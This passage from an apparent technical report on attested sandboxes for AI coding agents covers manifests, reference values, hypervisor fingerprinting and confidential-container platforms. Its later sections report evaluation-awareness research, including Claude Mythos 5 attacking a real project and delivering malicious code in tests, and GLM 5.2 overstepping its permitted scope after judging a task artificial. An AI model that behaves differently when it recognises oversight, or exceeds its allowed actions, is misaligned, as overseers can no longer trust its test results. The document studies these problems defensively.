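The document can also contain the attestation server's address and certificate and the rules for accepting container images, according to kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an article from a cloud platform that offers the same mechanism. The server's address needs protection because a host that could change it might direct the sandbox to a server the host controls.

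Contrast's policy lists the permitted container images by hash, along with the permitted environment variables, mount points and requests from the host. It also stops the host from starting extra processes in a container, which an administrator could otherwise use to gain access. But Edgeless Systems says the host can still start the containers in any order, leave some out, or omit environment variables. It also says that volumes other than a container's main one have no integrity check.

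These gaps could matter for the coding agent. Operators often filter network traffic with a separate container beside the main one. If the coding agent's egress filter worked this way, the host could leave it out and the evidence would still match. The agent program would therefore have to confirm that the filter was working before doing anything else. The repository would probably arrive on one of the unchecked volumes, so a measured program would also have to hash the files before the agent used them.

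### A manifest for the coding agent

A configuration manifest for the coding agent's job might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "image": "registry.example/agent-sandbox@sha256:4be1...90c2",
  "sandbox": {"runtime": "gVisor", "settings": "sha384:a7f0...113d"},
  "host_requests": {"default": "deny", "allow": ["start", "stop"]},
  "repository": {"commit": "7d20...e4b8", "files": "sha384:51cc...08fa"},
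  "credential": {"issuer": "git.customer.example", "scope": "read billing"},
  "egress": {
    "default": "deny",
    "agent_commands": ["packages.example:443"],
    "model_client": ["models.example:443"]
  },
  "packages": "sha384:c310...77ae",
  "tools": "sha384:0e92...d5b1",
  "model": "coder-2026-11-18",
  "system_prompt": "sha384:f64a...2c09"
}
```

The customer and the operator agree on this file, and its hash goes into MRCONFIGID. They must keep the exact bytes, because even an extra space would change the hash. The file leaves out the firmware and kernel because the platform's own registers hold their measurements.

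Writing the manifest can reveal details that the agreement left out. The customer agreed to one outside address, the package server. But in this design, a measured program inside the sandbox checks the system prompt and sends it to the model, so that program also needs to reach the model's provider. The manifest gives that program a separate rule, and the commands the agent runs can still contact only the package server.

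The hash proves which manifest the machine received. Whether an entry is true depends on what enforces it:

- A measured program can enforce the entries for the image, repository, tools and system prompt by hashing each item and refusing any that don't match.
- The egress entry means something if a firewall in the measured machine applies it and the agent can't change that firewall. If the operator's network equipment applies the rules, the entry is only a promise.
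- The credential entry describes a key, but the customer's Git server decides what the key can do. The customer can check the permissions there. The key itself doesn't belong in the manifest, which several parties will read.
- The model entry is a name chosen by the provider, who could put different weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) behind it. Checking this would require evidence from the provider's machines.

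The `packages` entry covers the libraries that the agent downloads during the job. It is the hash of a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library the project uses. The installer rejects any download that doesn't match the lock file, so one hash fixed before launch can cover hundreds of files that arrive later. If the agent decides that its fix needs an unlisted library, a strict installer blocks it, while a lenient one can only record what it installed.

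The bug report and the finished fix can't appear in the manifest because neither party has them when they approve it. Bicakci's proposal for using a TEE in AI-assisted reviews of grant applications handles similar material by producing a signed record for each application. The system hashes the applicant's file before and after removing hidden text and other invisible content. The record links both hashes to the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, and to the resulting evaluation. A record for the coding agent could link the hash of the bug report to the manifest and to the hash of the proposed fix, so that the operator couldn't present a fix made elsewhere as the product of this sandbox.

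### Where reference values come from

The verifier needs an approved value for every hash it checks. The operator can supply a list of these values, but one of them might belong to a program that copies the repository to a stranger. If nobody can trace a hash to readable source code, the hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. Customers have this problem with closed-source components, such as the Microsoft firmware that Eisoldt and colleagues examined.

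A reproducible build solves this for open-source software. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so the customer, or an expert they trust, can compile the published code and compare hashes. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as the compiler inserting the current time or a folder name, or the packaging program storing files in whatever order the disk returns them. To avoid this, developers set a fixed date, sort the files and specify the exact version of every tool. Someone still has to read the code, and a compiler with a hidden flaw would give everyone the same flawed file.

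Signed build provenance saves the customer from having to repeat the build. A build service compiles the code and signs a statement giving the resulting file's hash, the source version it came from, and the procedure used to build it. The customer checks the signature, but has to trust the service. An intruder who controls the service could sign a false statement, which an independent rebuild would expose if the build is reproducible.

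Public logs make it harder for an operator to give one customer different software from the rest. The publisher records the hash of each release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter undetected. The customer's verifier rejects any hash that is missing from the log. An operator could still prepare a version that spies on one customer, but it would have to list that version publicly. A listed release isn't necessarily safe, so this protection depends on someone watching the log for unexpected entries.

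None of these methods explains what a language model does. The publisher can hash the weights so that a customer can confirm two copies are identical, but the weights can't be read like source code, and repeating the training is rarely affordable and may not produce the same numbers. A model's hash is useful mainly for linking it to tests of the same weights.

### The cost of updates

Suppose six parts of the sandbox change independently (the firmware, kernel, container image, egress rules, tools and system prompt) and the customer approves three versions of each. If a single register combines all six in a fixed order, it has 3^6 = 729 acceptable values. Approving a fourth system prompt would add 3^5 = 243 more. If the parts could load in any order, each of the original 729 combinations could produce up to 720 values, for a total of up to 524,880.

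Checking an event log avoids this multiplication. The verifier first confirms that the log reproduces the signed register value, then looks up each entry separately, so it needs only 6 × 3 = 18 reference hashes. A fourth system prompt adds one hash, and withdrawing a kernel with a security flaw removes one.

Approving those 18 hashes still allows all 729 combinations, although the operator may have tested only a dozen. An older tool might be safe only with the stricter egress rules the operator used at the time. The policy can include a condition for each known conflict, but it would still allow any conflict nobody has noticed. A customer that wants only tested combinations could approve a dozen complete manifests, but would then need a new approval for every change.

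Under a signed policy, the signer approves each manifest or image, and the verifier accepts any that carries a valid signature from an approved key. The verifier therefore needs to store only the public key. However, old signatures remain valid, so an operator could bring back last year's image with a known flaw unless the policy also requires a minimum version or an expiry date. AWS provides a form of expiry for signed Nitro images, since an enclave fails to start if the certificate used to sign its image is no longer valid.

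Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes a similar arrangement for Confidential Space, a service that runs containers in confidential virtual machines. Google gives its own system images labels such as LATEST, STABLE and USABLE, and a customer's policy can require a label instead of a hash. Debug images get no label. An image stays LATEST for about a month. Google advises against requiring that label for long jobs, because a new release can replace the image as LATEST during a job, causing the workload to fail its next attestation. The coding agent's customer could avoid this by requiring STABLE, if it is willing to let Google decide which images qualify.

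### The Zero Energy setup error

An environment can match its reference values and still be set up incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to disclose a setup error when it published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

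In the test described in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to obtain the stored password hash of the administrator account in the research department's part of the network. The model was supposed to break into the externally reachable machines first, but a misconfigured router let it forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services directly from the Kali machine. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI said the models effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold.

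If AISI had attached signed measurements of only the Kali machine to every run, the measurements would have matched their reference values, because nothing was wrong with that machine. The error was in another part of the environment, and a fingerprint can expose errors only in the parts it includes.

If the fingerprint had included the router's configuration, whether verification could have caught the error would depend on how the error arose. If AISI had approved a correct configuration and someone had loaded a different one, the hashes would have differed, and a verifier could have stopped the first run. If the approved configuration already contained the mistake, AISI would have calculated the reference value from the faulty file, and every run would have matched it. The phrase Zorz quotes from AISI's technical report, "a network misconfiguration", fits both possibilities.

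Catching a mistake in the approved file requires comparing the file with what its designers intended. For example, they might have intended the router to drop any message that arrives from outside but has an inside source address. An engineer could check the configuration against that rule, or send a forged message and see whether it gets through. A routine connection test from the Kali machine would probably have missed the problem, because its messages would have carried the machine's real address. Publishing the configuration, rather than only its hash, would also have given outside experts a chance to spot the mistake.

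A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a setting was a mistake or a deliberate choice. Zorz reports that AISI deliberately turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly on virtual machines inside other virtual machines. AISI disclosed this choice. In a set of hashes, the missing protections and the faulty router would look the same, because both would be settings that matched the approved file.

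Measurements that included the flaw would still have helped with comparisons. Identical fingerprints in every run would show that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same unintended advantage and failed anyway, so the router error could not explain the difference between the models. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to split the next version into two tests, one where the model starts outside the network and one where it already has a way in. Each test would have its own fingerprint, so readers could tell the two sets of results apart from each other and from the December ones.

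A manifest would have had a better chance of catching an error at Irregular, a company that runs security tests on AI models. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that models gained internet access during tests because the isolation controls had not been configured, and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day. If a manifest had listed the egress rules, and measured software in the sandbox had been set not to start without them, the test would have stopped before the model ran its first command. But if the controls were on network equipment outside the sandbox, the manifest could have matched while the connection stayed open.

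## Can a sandbox be identified by probing it from inside?

A program inside the sandbox can sometimes discover what a manifest leaves out. For example, the coding agent's customer could supply a small test program to run beside the agent. The program could try to contact an address outside the egress rules, and a reply would reveal an open connection even if every hash matched. It could also check the processor's features, read the kernel version, list the attached devices and time a few operations. Together, these results form an environment fingerprint, but they are unsigned, so their value depends on who supplied them.

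| What the program examines | What it can tell apart | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Processor features | Processor models, and sometimes virtual from physical machines | The hypervisor |
| Kernel version and log | gVisor from ordinary Linux, and one release from another | Whoever supplies the kernel |
| Device list | Virtualisation products, which often present devices of their own | The hypervisor |
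| Network position | Cloud providers and regions, and which addresses answer | Whoever runs the network |
| Timing of operations | Virtual from physical machines, fast processors from slow ones | The hypervisor, with difficulty |
| Physical variation between chips | Individual machines of the same model | The hypervisor, if it hides the relevant counter or sensor |

### Answers that the host controls

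Google's Cloud Run service runs customers' programs either in gVisor or in small virtual machines. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how each keeps customers from learning about the host. gVisor writes its own version of the file that describes the processor, and substitutes its own values for the host's network address and uptime. In the virtual machines, the hypervisor can intercept `cpuid`, the instruction that reports the processor's features, and return a different result. A dishonest operator could use the same techniques to make a carelessly configured sandbox look like the approved one when probed.

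Timing is harder to fake. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argue in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that no practical hypervisor can pass for a physical machine under close inspection. One of their tests uses two processor cores. The first repeats an instruction that does nothing, while the second repeats `cpuid`, which makes the hypervisor intervene each time. The first core gets further ahead on a virtual machine than on a physical one. The hypervisor could hide the delay by slowing the machine's clocks, but it would have to keep all the clocks and operations consistent with one another. Simulating a machine that precisely made it about 25,000 times slower, and a program with any network connection could still compare the machine's time with an outside clock.

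This helps the coding agent's customer less than it seems to, because a dishonest operator only needs to make one virtual machine look like another, not like a physical machine. It can run both on the same hypervisor and processor model. Garfinkel and colleagues also set aside hypervisors that tamper with the detecting program, because tampering requires knowing the program in advance. But without a TEE, an operator that hosts the customer's test program can read it and change its output.

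Even with an honest operator, a matching fingerprint is only statistical evidence, whereas a signed measurement can be compared exactly. Suppose 1% of sandboxes are the approved kind, and these give the expected fingerprint 99% of the time, while other sandboxes give it 1% of the time by coincidence. Out of 10,000 sandboxes, 99 approved ones and 99 others will match, so a sandbox that matches is equally likely to be approved or not. Checking more properties makes coincidental matches less likely but doesn't protect against an operator who copies the expected answers.

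### Telling apart machines of the same model

Zhao and colleagues found that programs in Cloud Run could identify the physical machine underneath them, despite the measures that hide it. Processors have a counter that starts at zero when the machine boots and then rises at a constant rate. In gVisor, a program can read this counter directly and calculate when the host started:

boot time = current time − counter value / counter frequency

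If the processor's timestamp counter reads 1,728 trillion and runs at 2 GHz, the host started ten days (864,000 seconds) ago. Few machines start in the same second, so the boot time and processor model together nearly identify the host.

The researchers launched 800 containers at a time in each of three data centres and repeated the experiment five times. To find out which containers shared a machine, they had them all use the processor's random number generator at once and looked for congestion. They scored the fingerprints by the square root of precision × recall, where precision is the share of container pairs with matching fingerprints that were on the same machine, and recall is the share of pairs on the same machine whose fingerprints matched. A perfect score is 1. With boot times rounded to the nearest second, the average score was 0.9999.

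These fingerprints expire because the advertised frequency is slightly wrong. At 2 GHz, an error of 10 kHz moves the calculated boot time by 0.43 seconds a day, and the fingerprint expires when that time rounds to a different second. About a tenth of the fingerprints expired within two days.

In Cloud Run's virtual machines, the hypervisor subtracts the counter's value at launch, so a program can read only the age of its own virtual machine. The counter still runs at the host's true rate, which differs slightly between chips. The kernel records that rate only to the nearest 1 kHz, and each fingerprint matched two hosts on average. Precision fell to 0.48 and the score to 0.66.

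Zhao and colleagues studied attackers who try to get their code running on the same machine as a victim and spy on the victim through the shared hardware. Google classed their findings as an abuse risk. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) has since extended the work towards a general method for clouds where the provider chooses the machine.

Graphics processors vary in a similar way. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, 2022) showed that a script on a web page can tell apart devices with the same hardware and software by small speed differences among the GPU's execution units. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) showed that an ordinary program could distinguish running container images by reading the processor's frequency sensors, with up to 84.5% accuracy while several containers ran on different cores. The paper also tested the method on gVisor, Amazon's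 Firecracker microVMs and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

A customer could use a host fingerprint to check whether two jobs ran on the same machine, but not whether the machine was properly configured. Another tenant could use the same techniques to learn about the customer's sandbox.

### A time limit in place of a signature

In the 2000s, researchers tried to base attestation on timing alone for machines with no security chip. SWATT (2004) was designed for small embedded devices. The verifier sends the device a random challenge, which the device uses to pick memory locations in an unpredictable order and combine their contents into a checksum. The verifier, which has a copy of the expected contents, checks both the checksum and how long the device took to return it.

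Malicious code can keep a clean copy of the memory it has altered and redirect the checksum to that copy, but every redirection takes time. If the unmodified checksum takes 10 million steps of 20 processor cycles each, it finishes in 0.1 seconds at 2 GHz. Redirection that adds three cycles to each step would raise the time to 0.115 seconds, which would miss a tight deadline.

In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues applied the idea to a full-sized computer with an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor and no special hardware. They used it to build a detector for rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide in the kernel. The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) explains that Pioneer's checksum covers both its own code and the function that does the measuring.

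The method assumes that the verifier knows the exact processor and its speed, that nobody can find a faster way to compute the checksum, and that the machine gets no help from another one. In the example above, a 2.3 GHz processor would finish the dishonest version in exactly 0.1 seconds. Connection delays must also be shorter than the 15 milliseconds that separate the two versions, although a longer checksum widens that gap. *PowerAlert* (2017) notes that a later system by Kovah and colleagues measured time over a network. A cloud customer would have trouble with all of these assumptions, because the operator chooses the processor and has many faster machines available.

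*Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post from the month Pioneer appeared, called VMware's hypervisor "an existence proof of the system's vulnerability" and said that the designers had dismissed this possibility on unfounded assumptions. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented working attacks on the leading schemes, including one that compressed a device's legitimate code to make room for hidden code. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) concluded that the software-only techniques lacked concrete security guarantees.

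These schemes also have no secret keys, so a correct answer doesn't identify the machine that computed it. Timing-based research continues, for example in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) and in *RealSWATT*, where Surminski, Niesler and colleagues designed a version for industrial devices that must respond on schedule.

### How well do models recognise a test?

The agent inside the sandbox can run the same probes as the customer's test program, and it also reads the task, the files and the output from its tools. From these it may conclude that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

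The most direct way to measure this ability is to show a model a record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) applied this method to 12 models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, and the share of "test" answers became the record's score. A model's result was how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

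Such scores depend on the questions and records used. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. All the models also rated real sessions written by Claude models as more realistic than sessions written by others, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. These biases can be larger than the differences between the models.

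A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers therefore question models directly and also search their written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When AISI asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The newer model may have thought about tests less often, or recognised them without writing it down.

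A model's internal activity might reveal whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. This shows that the prompts differ inside the model, but not that the model took a particular prompt for a test. To get a reliable label for recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning it in words. They then tried three families of methods for detecting recognition from the model's activity before the sign appeared, but none consistently beat chance.

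Unprompted mentions also vary widely with the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found much higher rates in some models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which AISI carried out after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges in which another model wrote the reply to every command. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six in less than 10%.

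In one run, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub. It reasoned that no test environment could have a genuine GitHub certificate, and concluded that it had reached the real site. The simulator had made up the certificate along with everything else. Like the customer's test program on a dishonest host, the agent received only answers that someone else controlled.

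### Does recognition change behaviour?

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values skew what they tell users, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models. This suggests that the models had not already been acting as if they were in a test, because otherwise the sentence would have made little difference.

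Other evidence on whether awareness of evaluation changes behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which inserting or deleting thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a laboratory reproduction of that incident, the model GLM 5.2 decided that its task was an artificial test of ability and began trying actions outside its permitted scope. The researchers don't consider awareness the main cause of what they saw.

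A model's beliefs about its surroundings may not determine its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July test in simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would do harm, but it still attacked in every sampled run when it resumed the task.

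The results of the 100 challenges are harder to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the decline came from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests.

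Suppose two agents each misbehave in 2% of test runs, and never when they recognise the test. If the first recognises 2% of tests, it misbehaves in 0.02 / 0.98, or about 2%, of the remaining runs. If the second recognises 80%, it misbehaves in 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%, of the remaining runs. The second agent could therefore misbehave about five times as often in real use, despite the same test result. Agents' unprompted mentions of being tested give only a lower bound on how often they recognise tests, so evaluators can't simply correct for recognition.

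Attestation doesn't remove this uncertainty. Signed measurements could prove that the coding agent passed its safety tests in a sandbox with the same firmware, kernel, tools and egress rules as the customer's. But the result would apply to the customer's job only if the agent behaves the same way in both sandboxes.

### Making the test match the real environment

An obvious remedy is to make the two environments as similar as possible, which is worthwhile even if the agent never suspects a test. In the pilot runs for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a simulated database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that thought it had filtered the records received all of them with no error message. Faults like this one led the researchers to invalidate six pilot runs and discard 45 more. An agent connected to a database that reports such errors might have behaved differently.

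Fixing individual clues can reduce how often agents mention simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), researchers corrected repeated timestamps and placeholder sensor names after early agents noticed them. In 672 later runs, only three reports contained any form of the word "simulation", and in none of them did the agent claim to be in one. The researchers caution that the agents may still not have believed the setting was real.

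Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated clues in the environment from clues in the task. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarise the tasks. They then reran those tasks in a simulation with closely matching instructions and tools, gave models one real and one simulated session, and asked which was simulated. The best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so the matching had removed most of the clues in the environment. The models could still tell the simulation from real use when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often because the task's stakes were unusually high.

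With newer models, even the first part of that result is in doubt. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran models inside programs that developers use, such as Claude Code, though a simulator still wrote the tools' replies. They asked each model whether a test or a real session looked more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time.

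| Model | Test judged more realistic, before | With the real program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Many of these tests used dramatic tasks, so the researchers also restarted 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message and compared each with the original. With the task held fixed, no single technique got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to prefer the simulated version even 20% of the time, so the environment still revealed which sessions were simulated. The two studies used different real sessions and different questions, so they don't prove that newer models are better at detecting simulations, but they show that a simulation realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next.

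The coding agent's operator could go further than either study by testing the agent in the same attested image that customers get, with real commands and no simulator. This would remove the clues in invented replies. The task would still differ from real work, but Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion need not spoil a test if it is equally common in real use. An agent that half suspects every request to edit security settings is a test will be just as suspicious in its real jobs. The test therefore has to match real use in its mix of tasks as well as its software.

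Replaying real work is one way to get that mixture. In a method described by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a new model continues recorded conversations from real users. This produced rates of evaluation awareness close to those in ordinary traffic. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected judgments after they regenerated the last nine messages. Recordings also contain only what has already happened. The operator could learn a good deal about ordinary repairs by replaying last month's bug reports, but it may have no recording of a job in which the agent came across an administrator's password.

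## How are agents run inside attested environments?

An operator who wants to run every job in the same attested image needs a platform that can start such images routinely. One starting point is Kata Containers, an open-source program that runs each container in a small virtual machine. Services from Microsoft, Google and IBM can use it, but The Stack reported that using it on Amazon's Kubernetes service required renting whole physical servers.

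### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

On 9 November 2026, AWS launched an alternative, Nitro Sandboxes, which Cross describes in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (2026). The operator adds one line to a workload's Kubernetes settings, either `runtimeClassName: isolated-sandbox` or `runtimeClassName: confidential-sandbox`, and the workload starts in its own microVM. The program and its container image stay the same, and AWS charges only for the underlying machine.

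That machine, the parent, starts the sandboxes and gives them a share of its processor and memory. Vaughan-Nichols explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (2026) that each sandbox runs directly on the Nitro Hypervisor, beside the parent rather than inside it. This avoids the overhead of running one virtual machine inside another and lets the hypervisor protect the parent and the sandbox from each other. The two modes differ in how much of that protection they use.

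| Mode | What it protects | Whom it distrusts | Whom the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isolated-sandbox` | The parent and neighbouring workloads | The code in the sandbox | The parent's administrators and AWS |
| `confidential-sandbox` | The same, plus the sandbox's memory and secrets | The code in the sandbox and the parent's administrators | AWS |

Isolated mode protects the coding agent's operator from whatever the agent runs, but it gives the customer no evidence to check. In confidential mode, the hypervisor signs evidence about the software in the sandbox. The customer can then have KMS release the repository's key only to approved software, much as in the Nitro Enclaves example.

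Cross also writes that the usual Kubernetes commands keep working, including `kubectl exec`, which runs a command inside a workload. Cross does not limit this to isolated mode. If confidential mode also allowed `kubectl exec`, administrators could use it to get into the workload, as Schambach and colleagues warned. The customer should therefore confirm that the approved software refuses such commands before relying on the key policy.

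One of three trade-offs InfoQ lists from AWS's documentation is that a sandbox can't take direct control of a GPU (GPU passthrough). The operator therefore has to run a large model elsewhere, where the sandbox's attestation evidence doesn't cover it. In Cross's example, an agent calls models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, using a permission limited to that purpose instead of a long-lived key.

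A parent can also host at most five sandboxes per virtual CPU (vCPU), the unit in which clouds rent out processors. An operator serving the coding agent's customer and forty other firms, with one sandbox each, would need at least nine vCPUs. The third trade-off is that sandboxes get half the compute on machines with simultaneous multithreading, where each processor core runs two threads at once and counts as two vCPUs. This is probably because one thread per core is left idle to prevent programs from spying on each other through the hardware that the two threads share.

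Neither mode limits whom the agent can contact. Cross notes that an agent can still make unauthorised outbound calls from its own microVM, so the operator has to restrict them with Kubernetes network policies and AWS's firewall rules. The sandbox's measurements don't normally cover these policies and rules.

### What AWS proved about its hypervisor

Both modes depend on the Nitro Hypervisor. AWS has mathematically proved some properties of its most sensitive part, the Isolation Engine. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this as the only component that handles access to customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor must call a small set of the engine's functions to reach a virtual machine's memory, processor registers or devices. AWS made the proofs more practical by keeping the engine small and writing it in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors.

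A test shows that a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody tried. Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of the program has some property for every possible input and state. Saidi lists four proved properties:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified function does what its written specification requires.
- The code never encounters a runtime error.
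- The code never reads or writes memory outside its proper bounds.

So far, the proofs cover the functions that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS relies on testing for the rest. They also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. The proofs show that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification is right, so the code could lack a protection that the specification omits.

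Nitro Sandboxes run on most types of Nitro machine, but the Isolation Engine is available only on those with Graviton5, Amazon's own processor. An operator could therefore run the coding agent on an Intel machine, where the proofs don't apply. None of the six documented measurements for Nitro Enclaves identifies the hypervisor, so a customer who sees only those values has to trust Amazon that the verified version was running. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, but they would still need other evidence of which version a particular machine had loaded.

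### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers, the open-source project whose settings document appeared earlier, relies on the processor's manufacturer rather than the cloud provider to sign the evidence. It runs on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP and belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also oversees Kubernetes. Blake reports in *Fortanix Brings Confidential Computing to Kubernetes Pods* (2026) that the security company Fortanix added support for Confidential Containers to an AI platform in October 2026.

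Lee (2026) summarises the aim as isolating a workload from everything outside it, including the cloud provider and the Kubernetes control plane, the programs that decide where each workload runs and with what settings. The control plane normally also decides who gets secrets. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the ordinary arrangement, in which a workload presents an identity issued by Kubernetes and a secrets server returns the secrets its policy allows for that identity. An administrator who controlled the control plane could therefore start a different program under the coding agent's identity and collect its keys.

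Confidential Containers replaces that identity with hardware evidence. The confidential virtual machine sends this evidence to a key server, which the customer can run. The virtual machine itself downloads the container image, so the host never has to unpack it.

The customer can read the project's source code, but somebody has to assemble and maintain the parts that AWS would supply ready-made. Each pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes starts as one unit, gets its own confidential virtual machine, which becomes expensive when agents start other agents on demand.

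### Omega's nested trust domains

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, compared with about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one. AMD's design also allows only about 500 confidential virtual machines per host. Their research system, Omega, puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and creates barriers inside it.

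The barriers use a feature of SEV-SNP called virtual machine privilege levels. The processor stores separate permissions for each level on every memory page, and software at a more trusted level can take permissions away from less trusted levels. Omega uses three levels, and level 0 is the most trusted.

| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 | A small trusted monitor, which includes a virtual TPM and sets the other levels' permissions |
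| 1 | The Trusted Agent Platform, which controls storage, network and GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their requests |
| 2 | The agents and the program that runs the language model |

If an attacker takes over an agent through prompt injection and finds a flaw in its software, the processor still blocks access to the monitor and the orchestrator. But all the agents run at privilege level 2, so the privilege levels don't separate them from one another. The platform separates them by giving each agent its own page tables, which determine the memory a program can address. A flaw in the platform, which is built on Linux and has an orchestrator written in Python, could therefore expose every agent in the machine. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine avoids this shared weakness.

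Agents in Omega have no direct access to a network or disk and must send every request through the orchestrator. The platform encrypts each entry in long-term memory and attaches a number that only increases, which makes it possible to detect when the host has restored an old copy of the disk.

The model runs on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Before using the GPU, the platform checks its attestation evidence and agrees on encryption keys with it. The GPU then rejects requests from outside that connection. A separate program at level 2 holds the model and serves all the agents, which can send it prompts but can't read the model's weights.

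### Attesting only what changed

A customer of such a platform wants evidence about the agent and model as well as the machine, ideally for every job. Hashing everything each time would be slow because a model's weights can fill many gigabytes. Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation, which measures long-lived parts once and reuses the results.

1. When the machine starts, the processor measures the monitor. The firmware and the platform are measured as they load, and startup stops if either fails to match a reference value built into the monitor. The platform also obtains the GPU's evidence.
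2. On first use, the customer sends a nonce. Omega returns a signed AMD report whose data field covers the nonce, the GPU's report and a new connection key.
3. When the customer submits a job, Omega measures the agent, its model and its data if it hasn't done so already, and stores the results.
4. After the job, it measures the request, the customer's policy and the answer, and returns these with the stored measurements and a second nonce.

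In the researchers' tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the request and answer about 0.2 seconds. Repeating all of these steps for each of ten jobs would take 257 seconds. Attesting the platform, model and agent only once would reduce this to 27.5 seconds.

The stored measurement of the model describes the weights as Omega loaded them. It remains accurate for later jobs only if nothing has altered the weights in memory since, and Omega doesn't try to detect components that an attacker compromises after they are measured. The barriers inside the machine therefore help keep the measurement accurate as well as protect the agents' privacy.

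Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They proved that if a customer accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the answer for that request, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are sound and that Omega's connection to its registry of agents and models is secure. The proof covers only the protocol, so bugs in the software implementing it could still cause a false result.

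### Rules for what Omega's agents may do

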